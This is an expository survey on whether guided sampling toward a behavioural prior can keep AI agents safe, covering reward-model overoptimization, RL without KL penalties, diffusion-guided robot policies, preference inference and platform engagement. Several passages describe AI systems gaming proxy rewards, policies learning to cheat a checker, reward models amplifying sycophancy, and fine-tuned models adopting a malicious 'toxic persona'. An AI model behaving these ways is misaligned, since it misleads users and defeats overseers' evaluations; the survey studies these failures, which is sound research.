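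The best-known measurements for language models come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for the truth and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments and optimized language models against these proxies. They could then compare the proxy reward with the gold reward at every distance from the base policy.

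The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, the gain in gold reward followed

R(d) = d·(a − b·d)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d·(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. A larger reward model gave a higher and later peak. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning.

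With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold reward in the first formula peaks at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25 nats. Best-of-n has a divergence of about log n − (n − 1)/n, so it reaches the peak at roughly 1,400 answers. At 25 nats, the formula gives no gain over the starting model.

In the same experiments, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence without measurably improving the gold reward. It worked much like early stopping. In the later image result, by contrast, the penalty preserved quality at a higher reward than early stopping would have allowed. The effect of a penalty thus seems to depend on the task and the settings, and Gao and colleagues warned that their finding might be sensitive to such choices.

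These curves come from models that are now several generations old, and the "true" scores themselves came from a network. Later work confirmed the general shape and found ways to reduce the decline. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models and combined their scores cautiously, for example by taking the lowest. This practically eliminated the decline in best-of-n sampling, and did so in reinforcement learning when used with a small KL penalty. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles reduced the problem but did not remove it, because all the reward models sometimes made the same mistake.

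Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem either. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a language model directly on human comparisons between answers. Performance again rose and then fell as the divergence grew, sometimes before the model had finished one pass through the training data.

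The curves rise before they fall, and better evaluators move the peak further out, so these results don't show that optimization must end in disaster. But given these curves, we can't assume that an evaluator is trustworthy just because the average divergence is small. The size of the drop also depends on how the evaluator's errors are distributed, since very large errors on rare outputs do much more damage than small errors everywhere.

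### Agents trained without a KL penalty

The analogy assumes that something holds the agent near its prior. In guided image generation, the diffusion model pulls the sample toward the prior at every step. A language model trained with reinforcement learning starts at the base policy, but only a KL penalty or some similar device keeps pulling it back there.

Several published recipes for training reasoning models leave the penalty out. Reasoning models are language models that write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an influential example, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. It argues that learning to reason at length takes a model far from its starting distribution, so a penalty for leaving that distribution is unnecessary.

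Others give different reasons for dropping the penalty. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that a program can check a mathematical answer against the known solution. This checker stays equally accurate as the model changes, so they see less need to keep the model near its old outputs. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory needed for a second copy of the model. In *Magistral*, Mistral AI (2025) reports that its model moved far from the starting point even with the penalty, and that the second copy was not worth the resources it used.

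These recipes still limit how much the model changes in one update, but they measure the change from a recent version of the model. *DAPO* stops encouraging an option once its probability has risen by 28% within a round. If an option's probability rose by that much in each of 50 rounds, it would end up about 230,000 times its starting value. Many small permitted changes can therefore take the model far from its base policy.

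The practice is not universal. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) keeps a KL penalty during long training runs but periodically replaces the reference model with a recent version of the trained one. Companies publish little about how they train their most capable commercial models. Most published recipes are for tasks with checkable answers, and their results may not carry over to training on human preferences.

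Defenders can reply that reinforcement learning tends to stay near the base policy even without a penalty. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue this in *RL's Razor*, which compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy answers that someone else supplies. When both methods reached the same performance on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. The KL divergence between the old and new models, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model would forget.

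Their explanation is that reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers it has generated itself. It can only reinforce answers that it already produces sometimes. A simple case shows why this favors small changes. Suppose the base policy solves a problem with probability s, and consider every policy that always solves it. For any such policy,

KL(π‖base) = KL(π‖base given success) + log(1/s)

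The first term on the right is zero only if the new policy keeps the base policy's successful answers in their original proportions. So the closest policy that always succeeds is the base policy conditioned on success, and its distance from the base policy is log(1/s). Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under idealized assumptions, that on-policy training with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the closest successful policy that the model can represent.

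Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer some independent support in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Reasoning models solved more problems than their base models on the first attempt, but when each model had many attempts, the base models caught up and often overtook them. Much of the training had apparently made the models produce solutions the base models could already find more often. *ProRL* disputes that this holds in general, reporting that longer training produced solutions its base model failed to find even in many attempts.

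The reply has two limits. First, the distance log(1/s) is small only if the base policy's success rate, s, is already fairly high. For a task it solves once in a million attempts, the nearest successful policy is 13.8 nats away, so the typicality argument still applies to the hardest tasks. Second, "success" means whatever the evaluator accepts, which can include cheating. Suppose the base policy solves a task honestly 1% of the time and passes by cheating 0.1% of the time. The closest policy that always passes then cheats in about 9% of cases.

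*RL's Razor* also supports only a relative claim, that reinforcement learning stays closer to the base policy than supervised fine-tuning does. Mistral AI reports that reinforcement learning can still move a policy far from its base in a long run. Current agents therefore have some tendency to stay near a behavioral prior, but they do so less reliably than a guided image sampler.

Defenders and critics of the analogy disagree on four questions. The first is whether a prior learned from human behavior contains what people would endorse or only what they do. The second is how much harm an agent can do within a small KL budget by concentrating its deviations from the prior in a few decisive actions. The third is whether small deviations stay small over long tasks, which defenders are more confident about than critics. The fourth is whether an evaluator remains reliable once the agent's actions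 change the world and the people who judge it.

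## Agents that choose actions by guided sampling

Engineers have built agents that choose their actions with a guided diffusion model, mostly to control simulated robots. The prior comes from recorded behavior, and the score estimates how well an action or plan will turn out. These agents are the most direct test of the analogy so far.

### From whole plans to single actions

Diffuser, which Michael Janner and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the kind of planner that defenders of the analogy describe. It generates a whole sequence of situations and actions at once, and classifier guidance steers the sampling toward plans with a high predicted reward. The agent carries out the first action of the plan, observes the result and plans again.

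Later that year, Anurag Ajay and colleagues presented Decision Diffuser, which uses classifier-free guidance instead. Given a label such as "high total reward", it generates a sequence of situations, and a separate network infers the actions that lead from each one to the next. Both systems did well on standard simulated tasks such as making a robot walk, but both generated the world's responses as part of the plan, which causes problems when those responses are unpredictable.

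More recent methods often guide only the agent's next few actions. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, CFGRL, which comes closest to applying the shared formula.

### A guided policy that improves on its data

CFGRL learns from a fixed collection of recorded behavior, without trying anything out during training. Its base policy imitates the recordings, and its score is the advantage of an action a in a situation s:

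A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected future reward if the agent takes action a and then follows the base policy, and V(s) is the expected future reward if it follows the base policy from the start. A positive advantage means that the action is better than the base policy's average choice. The new policy is the product

π(a|s) ∝ base(a|s)·f(A(s, a))^w

where w is the guidance weight. If f is the exponential function and w = 1/β, this is the tilted distribution again, with the advantage as the reward. But f can be any bounded, non-negative function that never falls as the advantage rises.

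Frans and colleagues prove that for any such f, and any weight of zero or more, the product policy earns at least as much reward on average as the base policy. They first show that within one situation, moving probability toward actions with higher Q cannot lower the average Q. By a standard theorem, a policy whose choices are at least as good as the base policy's in every situation, as measured by the base policy's Q, then earns at least as much reward overall. This result supports the defenders more strongly than any generated image does, although it assumes exact advantages and exact sampling.

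In the main version, f is a simple yes-or-no test. Every recorded action gets an optimality label o, which is 1 if its advantage is zero or more and 0 otherwise. As usual in classifier-free guidance, one network learns to generate actions both with and without the label. To choose an action, the sampler starts from noise and takes 16 steps in the direction

v = (1 − w)·v(no label) + w·v(o = 1)

where each v on the right is the network's predicted direction toward a clean action. (The network uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which this direction converts exactly into the score.) With w = 0 the agent imitates all the recordings, and with w = 1 it imitates only the actions labeled 1.

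In theory, there should be no reason to raise the weight above 1, because the test outputs only 0 or 1 and the ideal policy is therefore the same for every positive weight, as Frans and colleagues point out. Yet they found that changing the weight could improve performance, much as guidance kept moving the samples in the toy example with two separate classes of data. CFGRL's gains with this label are therefore partly evidence about how guided samplers behave, and weaker evidence about tilted distributions.

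The tests covered 17 simulated tasks, including steering a four-legged robot through a maze and placing a nut on a peg with a robot arm. All methods used the same learned estimate of Q. CFGRL had the best average success rate, or tied for it, on 13 of the 17. On one version of the nut task it succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 16% for the best alternative. It did clearly worse than other methods on some tasks, including one large maze where it succeeded 75% of the time, compared with another method's 98%. Results often varied widely between training runs.

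A second set of tests used no value estimates. The agent receives a goal, such as a position in a maze, and learns from the recordings which actions came before reaching it. Here f is the estimated chance of reaching the goal, so the weight does change the ideal policy. A weight of 1 is ordinary imitation of the recordings that reached the goal. The table compares it with a weight of 3 on selected tasks.

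| Task | Success at w = 1 | Success at w = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Move a point through a giant maze | 4% | 30% |
| Move one cube, using camera images | 13% | 37% |
| Walk a humanoid through a medium maze | 8% | 19% |
| Move a point through a maze with teleporters | 46% | 41% |
| Move two cubes, using camera images | 10% | 7% |
| Solve a 4×4 button puzzle | 0% | 0% |

Success generally rose with the weight, but on some tasks it fell again beyond a certain point. Frans and colleagues suggest that the policy had moved too far from the recorded data, but they give no general threshold. The same thing happens with images. Neither imitation nor stronger guidance ever solved the puzzle, which illustrates that guidance also needs some useful behavior to build on.

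CFGRL handles its evaluator with some care. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this matters. An estimate of Q may be far too high for actions missing from the recordings, because no data corrects it. Training then uses those estimates to compute others, so the error spreads. CFGRL asks for the value only of recorded actions, so the value network never scores an action that the sampler has invented. Methods that follow the gradient of Q lack this protection. Dong and colleagues guide their policy by Q and try to repair the estimate instead, by adding a correction at each update:

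η·(Q of the recorded behavior − current estimate of Q)

where η sets the size of the correction. If the current estimate is higher than the value of the recorded behavior, the correction lowers it, and if it is lower, the correction raises it.

### Robots guided toward familiar and unfamiliar motions

Two robotics papers from June 2026 use guidance in nearly opposite ways. Lin, Shakkottai and colleagues (2026) steer a robot back toward its demonstrations in *ReGuide*. They trained diffusion policies on only 10 to 80 demonstrations per task, so a small error could take the robot into a situation the demonstrations didn't cover. A second network predicts where the planned actions would lead, and guidance favors actions predicted to lead to situations from the same stage of the demonstrations.

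Guidance alone helped only a little. On a task in which two robot arms pass an object between them, success rose from 46.6% to 51.4%, and the gains on three other tasks were two percentage points or less. Training on the successful guided attempts helped much more, raising success to 70.6% on the two-arm task and from 3.1% to 24.0% on a difficult tool-hanging task. Guided attempts also made better training data than the same number of unguided ones.

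The method switches guidance off when the robot is close to the demonstrations or very far from them. In the two-arm task, switching it off only when close gave a gain of 1.4 points over no guidance, while switching it off in both cases gave 4.4. Far from the demonstrations, the predicting network's output is unreliable, and its gradient can point toward poor actions. The engineers had to decide when to stop using the guidance signal, since the diffusion model did not correct for bad guidance.

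Yu, Sanokowski and Khadiv (2026), in *Guided Discovery of New Behaviors using Diffusion Policies*, steer a policy away from common behavior to find useful motions that it rarely produces. Ordinary guidance can make a robot's motions infeasible, so their sampler generates a batch of candidates, weights each one to correct for the bias of guided sampling, and resamples by weight. The score also has a target level of rarity, so it penalizes motions that are too rare or too common.

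The researchers measured rarity by comparing samples with the policy's normal output. About 59% of guided samples fell between the 90th and 98.5th percentiles of rarity, and none were rarer. Ordinary sampling put about 5% in that range. Generating many candidates and selecting the rare ones put 55% there, but 8% were too strange. An optimizer then repaired the rare motions in simulation, and only successful ones entered the training data. Some of these motions, such as an unusual grip on a can, also worked when replayed on a real robot.

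This partly answers the objection that a prior confines an agent to typical behavior. A prior can contain useful rare actions, and guidance can find them. But the robot needed a repair step and a reliable test of success before it could learn from these actions. An unusual grip also differs only modestly from the demonstrations.

### How conditioning on success adds luck

An image sampler sets every pixel, so if someone asks for a picture of a winning lottery ticket, it can draw one. An agent sets only its own actions, so it can buy a ticket but can't choose the winning number. A planner that generates whole trajectories fills in that number the same way it fills in the agent's actions.

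Suppose that under its prior, an agent buys a lottery ticket 10% of the time and otherwise works. Work always gives a reward of 1. The ticket has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a reward of 100 and otherwise gives nothing, so its average reward is 0.1. With a KL penalty of β = 10, tilting multiplies each trajectory's probability by exp(reward/10).

| Trajectory | Prior probability | Reward | Share after tilting |
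|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a ticket and win | 0.0001 | 100 | 66.8% |
| Buy a ticket and lose | 0.0999 | 0 | 3.0% |
| Work | 0.9 | 1 | 30.2% |

The agent now buys a ticket about 70% of the time. In the tilted trajectories, about 96% of the tickets it buys win, and the average reward is about 67. But a real ticket still wins once in 1,000 times, so the agent earns about 0.37 on average, less than half the 0.91 it would have earned by following its prior.

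Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, identifies the cause. Conditioning a model of trajectories on good results changes the model's beliefs about the world as well as its choice of actions. For an action with a random reward r, tilting whole trajectories replaces the expected reward E[r] with

β·log E[exp(r/β)]

A single very good outcome can dominate this expression even if it is unlikely. The expression's value is about 31 for the ticket and 1 for work. Lowering β strengthens the guidance and makes the error worse. The ticket's apparent value is 0.17 at β = 100 and about 93 at β = 1.

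Levine describes the agent as assuming that it can influence the world's odds, with a penalty for each departure from the true ones. In the lottery, raising the chance of winning from 0.1% to 96% has a divergence of about 6.4 nats, giving a penalty of 64 units of reward at β = 10. The change adds about 96 units of expected reward, so it looks very favorable to the agent, even though the agent can't actually improve the odds.

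The problem disappears when the world's responses are predictable, because there are no odds to change. Most standard tests of these agents are predictable or nearly so, including the simulated walking tasks on which Diffuser and Decision Diffuser did well, so good results on them can hide the error.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed this in practice with Decision Transformer. This agent predicts its next action from what has happened so far and the total reward the user requests, and it is not a diffusion model. In their simplest test, one action always gives a reward of 1, while two others are gambles that lose on average. One of the gambles sometimes also pays exactly 1. A third of the recordings that earned 1 show that gamble, which loses 2.5 on average. If a user requests a reward of 1, an agent that imitates those recordings earns an average of −0.17,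 however many recordings it has.

The trained agent behaved much as this calculation predicts. Even with the best choice of requested reward, it averaged about −0.02, whereas always taking the safe action would have earned 1. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, it won about 57% of its games, compared with 81% for a method that corrects for luck. Increasing the data from 5% to 100% of five million recorded steps did not help. For the third test, Connect Four against an opponent with a random weakness, the paper gives two different scores for Decision Transformer, 0.8 in a table and at most 0.2 in the text. Both are below the 0.99 scored by the method that corrects for luck.

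These results are evidence against the hope that better generators will make guided planning reliable. Even a perfect model of past trajectories would make the same mistake, because every lottery winner bought a ticket, although buying one loses money on average.

### Guiding actions by their expected results

Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, such an agent can reliably achieve a requested result only if conditioning on the result leaves the world's responses to its actions unchanged. Their corrected method, ESPER, groups the recordings so that knowing a recording's group doesn't help predict the world's random responses. It then labels each recording with its group's average reward. In the lottery, one group would contain everyone who bought a ticket, including the winners, with an average of 0.1, and the other would contain everyone who worked, with an average of 1.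 An agent asked for a reward of 1 would then choose to work.

Levine's repair changes the mathematics instead. The agent may change its actions, but the world's odds stay fixed. The value of an action is then its immediate reward plus the expected value of the situation that follows:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(next situation)]

With this repair, the agent in the lottery example multiplies the probability of buying a ticket by exp(0.1/10) and the probability of working by exp(1/10). It buys a ticket about 9% of the time and earns about 0.92 on average, slightly more than it would earn by following its prior.

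CFGRL gets the same protection by using the advantage, which is already an average over everything the world might do. The prior's average reward is 0.91, so buying a ticket has an advantage of −0.81 and working has an advantage of +0.09. Only working gets the label 1, and a perfectly trained agent with a guidance weight of 1 would always work. Guiding a whole trajectory can also be safe if the score depends only on the agent's choices. Jackson, Matthews and colleagues (2024), in *Policy-Guided Diffusion*, produce artificial training data by guiding trajectories toward actions that a new policy would take. Their ideal formula multiplies each recorded trajectory's probability by the product, over all its steps, of

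new policy's probability of the action / old policy's probability of the action

The outcome does not appear in this ratio, so a lucky trajectory gets no extra weight for being lucky.

The defenders' planner, which conditions on a good outcome, falls somewhere in between. A fixed yes-or-no goal has no rare, outsized payoff to chase, and the probability that an action will reach it already accounts for chance. In the ideal case, the theorem behind CFGRL applies, and conditioning cannot make the agent reach the goal less often than its prior. But a yes-or-no goal treats all failures alike. Suppose the prior is equally likely to take either of two actions, one that succeeds 90% of the time and fails harmlessly, and one that succeeds 95% of the time and fails disastrously. Conditioning on success picks the dangerous action 51% of the time, and a guidance weight of 10 raises this to 63%. Guiding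 by expected reward would favor the safer action, provided that the reward fully reflected how bad the disaster would be.

### True rewards and short tasks

That last condition is mostly met in these experiments. The simulator detects whether the robot reached the goal or hung up the tool, which is what the researchers want. The learned estimates of Q can be wrong, but they estimate the right quantity. Too much guidance therefore lowers the measured success rate, and the engineers can turn the weight down. If the reward were only a proxy, the measured score might keep rising while the real results got worse, as it did in the experiments with language models and reward models. We cannot infer from a good result for CFGRL how the method would perform with a mistaken reward.

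The priors are also narrow. They come from recordings of robots doing the task at hand or a similar one, so they contain few of the harmful actions that a model of human behavior might include. Frans and colleagues tested CFGRL only in simulation, as Lin and colleagues did with their method. Yu and colleagues used a real robot, but only to replay motions that had already succeeded in simulation.

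Finally, the tasks are short compared with the work people might give a capable agent. A typical task is to cross a maze or move a few objects, and the agent can't do much outside it. If a simulated robot arm drops a nut, the next attempt begins with the nut back on the table.

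## What people do and what they endorse

A model of human behavior in general, unlike one trained on recordings of a robot arm, covers what people do when they are tired, tempted or afraid of losing their jobs. People may therefore regret an action that is typical of them, whereas a picture that is typical of photographs is already acceptable.

Suppose a clerk notices that the company has overcharged a customer, who is unaware of it. On reflection, nearly everyone would say the clerk should tell the customer, so this is the endorsed act. Suppose most clerks nevertheless say nothing, so silence is the usual act. A language model that continues the story may predict something else. Its training text includes novels and news reports, in which clerks who find errors are more likely to forge the accounts or call a journalist than clerks in an ordinary office are. The model may also spread its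 prediction over several kinds of clerk.

A behavioral prior describes only one of these three acts, the predicted one. All three may differ for the clerk, but the distinction hardly matters for goldfinches, because a typical goldfinch picture is both what people accept and what a well-trained generator produces.

### The same price for good and bad acts

Suppose the prior gives silence a probability of 98%, telling the customer 1%, and altering the records to hide the error 1%. By the earlier formula for unusual options, telling the customer becomes as likely as silence only if its reward is higher by

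β·log(0.98 / 0.01) ≈ 4.6β

The figure for altering the records is exactly the same, so an endorsed act that people rarely perform is as costly to reach as an equally rare bad one. The ratio between the two rare acts is

tilted(tell) / tilted(alter) = exp( (r(tell) − r(alter)) / β )

The choice between honesty and forgery now depends only on the evaluator, not on the prior. The table shows the result at β = 1 for two evaluators. Both give silence a reward of 0 and telling the customer a reward of 5. The sound evaluator gives forgery 0, while the flawed one gives it 6 because it mainly checks whether the accounts look clean.

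| Act | Base probability | Share with sound evaluator | Share with flawed evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 98% | 39.6% | 15.1% |
| Tell the customer | 1% | 60.0% | 22.8% |
| Alter the records | 1% | 0.4% | 62.1% |

A stronger KL penalty would prevent most of the forgery, but it would also bring back the silence, because a policy kept close to the prior will usually do what people usually do, even when that is wrong.

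Real priors may weight these acts less evenly than this one does. If both acts are rare but people admit mistakes far more often than they forge records, the prior favors admitting them. But that preference reflects only how often people do each thing, and the evaluator still has to supply any further preference for the act people endorse. Engineers usually build evaluators from human behavior too, such as clicks, purchases and ratings, so an evaluator can also reflect what people do rather than what they endorse.

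### Choices that people would like to change

In economics, a person's revealed preferences are the ones that would explain their choices. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) contrasts them with normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. Normative preferences are close to endorsed preferences, although a person may, on reflection, endorse a sacrifice that is against their own interests.

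Retirement savings illustrate the contrast. At four American companies, when employees had to sign up for the savings plan, 25% to 43% had joined six months after being hired. When the companies enrolled everyone automatically and let them opt out, 86% to 96% were in the plan. The enrollment method almost certainly didn't change the employees' interests. In a survey at one company, two-thirds of respondents said they were saving too little. A third of these planned to save more within two months, but almost none did.

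Beshears and colleagues identify five conditions that make choices a poor guide to interests: passive acceptance of a default, complexity, lack of experience, marketing, and costs and benefits that arrive at different times. They illustrate the last with an investment that costs 4 units of well-being and returns 6 units one period later. A person who counts anything that is not immediate at half its value plans to make the investment, because in advance it is worth −2 + 3 = 1. When the time comes to invest, it is worth −4 + 3 = −1, and the person backs out. An observer who sees only the behavior would conclude that this person does not want to invest.

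To get closer to people's interests, one can make them choose without a default, give more weight to experienced people's choices, consult those with relevant training, or ask people directly. New credit card holders, for example, pay about four times as much in fees as experienced ones, which suggests that many early fees are mistakes. None of these methods is ideal, so Beshears and colleagues recommend using them together. An evaluator built this way would be better than one trained on choices alone, but someone would have to decide which choices count as mistakes.

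### Why more observation is not enough

One might hope that a powerful learner with enough data could work out which choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior alone cannot settle this. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behavior and includes all the person's biases. The learner knows the person's policy π perfectly and looks for a pair that satisfies

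p(R) = π

For any R, some planner satisfies the equation, such as one that ignores its input and always produces π. A smoker might therefore enjoy smoking and be fully rational, want to quit and lack self-control, or have no preferences and act by reflex. Watching the smoker for longer cannot rule out any of these, because the learner already predicts the smoker's behavior perfectly.

Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, which here means the one that the shortest computer program can describe. But some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that the person is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what they do. Another is that the person always does what they value least. Given the policy, either takes only a line or two to write down, while a sensible explanation has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision.

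Even if the learner finds the sensible account, another account predicts the same behavior. It gives the person exactly the opposite values and a planner that works against those reversed values. This adds only two minus signs, so the learner cannot use simplicity to tell a person's values from their opposite.

The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the correct account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible accounts are always complicated, and they support this with evidence about human biases. They don't consider the problem hopeless, because people routinely judge one another's motives and often agree. From this agreement they infer that people share assumptions about what counts as rational, which they call normative assumptions. A designer can build some of these into a learner.

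This weakens the comparison with faces. Every photograph in a collection of faces is an example of what the network should produce, but a recorded action has no label showing whether the person was right to take it. Defenders can answer that a language model also learns from apologies, advice, diaries and court judgments, in which people judge their own and others' actions. That is a large advantage over learning from clicks. But somebody still has to make the normative assumption that these statements are better evidence of people's values than their conduct is.

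### What users watch and what they want to see

Online platforms already optimize for human choices on a large scale. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare them to a host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it, though the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

In their model, the platform sincerely wants to benefit its users but sees only how long they stay. A user gets a value v from each item until they have had enough, which happens after n items on average. Each item also costs them 1 unit of value because they could be doing something else. After they have had enough, each item still has a chance h of drawing them into the next one on impulse. The expected length of a visit and its net benefit are then

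length = n + h/(1 − h)

benefit = n·(v − 1) − h/(1 − h)

The table uses v = 2.

| Content | n | h | Length of visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Harder to stop | 10 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Harder still to stop | 10 | 0.909 | 20 | 0 |

The platform cannot tell the second and fourth rows apart, although one user benefits twice as much as before and the other not at all. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can only make its content harder to stop, the setting with the longest visits leaves the user with zero benefit. If the content is any harder to stop than that, the user stops visiting altogether. Under other conditions in the model, engagement and user benefit rise together, but the platform cannot tell from the length of visits which conditions apply.

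Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured the gap on Twitter. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected, for each one, the first ten tweets that Twitter ranked by predicted engagement and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from.

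Compared with the most recent tweets, the tweets Twitter's ranking selected were angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. The researchers also asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Users slightly preferred the ranked selection overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the recent ones, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that its ranking made people spend more time on the site.

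These differences are modest, and people preferred the ranking overall, so the audit doesn't show that people's choices are generally worthless as a guide to what they want. The gap appeared mainly in political tweets, where anger holds attention, and averaging over all tweets would have hidden it.

Milli and colleagues reordered each user's tweets by the answers to that question. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it had fewer tweets from the user's opponents and less hostility toward the user's own side. Hostility toward opponents stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favor of less hostile tweets largely fixed this, but the researchers chose that rule, not the users. People's answers to a quick survey can thus differ from what they would endorse on reflection. The reordering used only about 20 tweets per user, and the audit could not measure how a ranking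 changes its users over time.

### Raters who prefer agreement

Language models are trained more on ratings than on clicks, and a rating is at least a deliberate judgment. But people may give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, which can teach models to flatter users and endorse their mistakes, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) studied the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. Selecting answers more strongly by that model's scores had mixed effects overall, but it increased two kinds of sycophancy: matching feedback to the user's opinion of a text, and repeating the user's errors. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that users clearly preferred assistants that validated them unconditionally, even though such assistants could worsen their judgment.

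Newer evidence suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weaker and less uniform than many assumed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreeing with someone who is right is not a fault. For three collections of human ratings, they used a language model to grade how far answers agreed with users and whether the users' claims were valid. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled raters from five countries to study differences in values.

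Much of the preference for agreeable answers occurred where agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment. This gives the analogy some support, since raters do not always reward flattery and a better way of collecting ratings may help. But the two collections also contain different conversations, so the raters' instructions may not explain the whole difference.

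Optimization can turn a weak preference into a strong one. In HH-RLHF comparisons, excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer with odds of about 1.43 to 1. Reward models usually represent such odds as a difference in reward equal to their logarithm, which is 0.35 here. Suppose a reward model attributes all of this difference to agreement, and the base policy is equally likely to give either of two answers. The agent then prefers the agreeable answer by 1.43 to 1 at β = 1, and by about 35 to 1 at β = 0.1.

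Real training may amplify the preference much less. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model with an automated judge in place of human raters. They chose values such as empathy and supportiveness because these were likely to make the judge favor sycophancy. After 1,000 training steps, models whose judge emphasized one of these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models whose judge played it down. Simply placing a profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models.

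### Villains in the training text

A model trained on human text learns to imitate bad characters as well as ordinary people. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied what happens when further training makes one of the bad characters more likely. Betley and colleagues had found that training GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on the car advice suggested robbing a bank.

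To look for a cause, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. One feature became more active in every misaligned model they examined. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced such answers.

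Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining, the first stage of training on large amounts of text, teaches a model many characters, and that later training on bad advice strengthens those who would give it. A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose 1% of the prior's advisers are malicious and give bad advice 90% of the time, while the rest are careful and do so 1% of the time. After one piece of bad advice, the probability that the adviser is malicious is

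0.01·0.9 / (0.01·0.9 + 0.99·0.01) ≈ 48%

and after two pieces it is about 99%. From then on, the best prediction is malicious behavior on every subject. Always playing the malicious adviser has a divergence of at most log 100, or about 4.6 nats, however long the conversation lasts. In this example, staying near the prior doesn't mean staying near a decent person, because the malicious character is part of the prior.

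Training on examples of bad advice gives a model a lot of information about how to misbehave. But Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, where a reasoning model received only a score for wrong answers. They take this as a sign that the training drew on something already in the model.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of such features in the training text. Training on harmful advice made four openly available models give misaligned answers to 17–35% of test questions. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model raised the rate to as much as 62%, while strengthening randomly chosen features almost never had an effect. The researchers then searched one million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found recurring stories of villains,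 domination and harmful agency. They used these documents as a substitute for the models' actual training text, which the developers don't disclose.

When Vetter and colleagues trained models on the retrieved documents themselves, the models did not reliably become misaligned. Training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did change their behavior. Training on text about villains therefore seems less dangerous than training on answers written as a villain would give them. This partly supports the defenders, since a prior can contain a bad character that doesn't appear in normal use. Further training can still bring the character out, even if it wasn't meant to teach malice.

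### Improving the prior

Defenders reply that the prior also contains moral argument and much ordinary decency. Most people return borrowed books and stop at red lights, usually without thinking about it. Training can bring out good characters as well as bad ones. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become malicious after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. The malicious answers almost disappeared after 35 small training steps. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, although neither dataset was about malice. They caution that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove.

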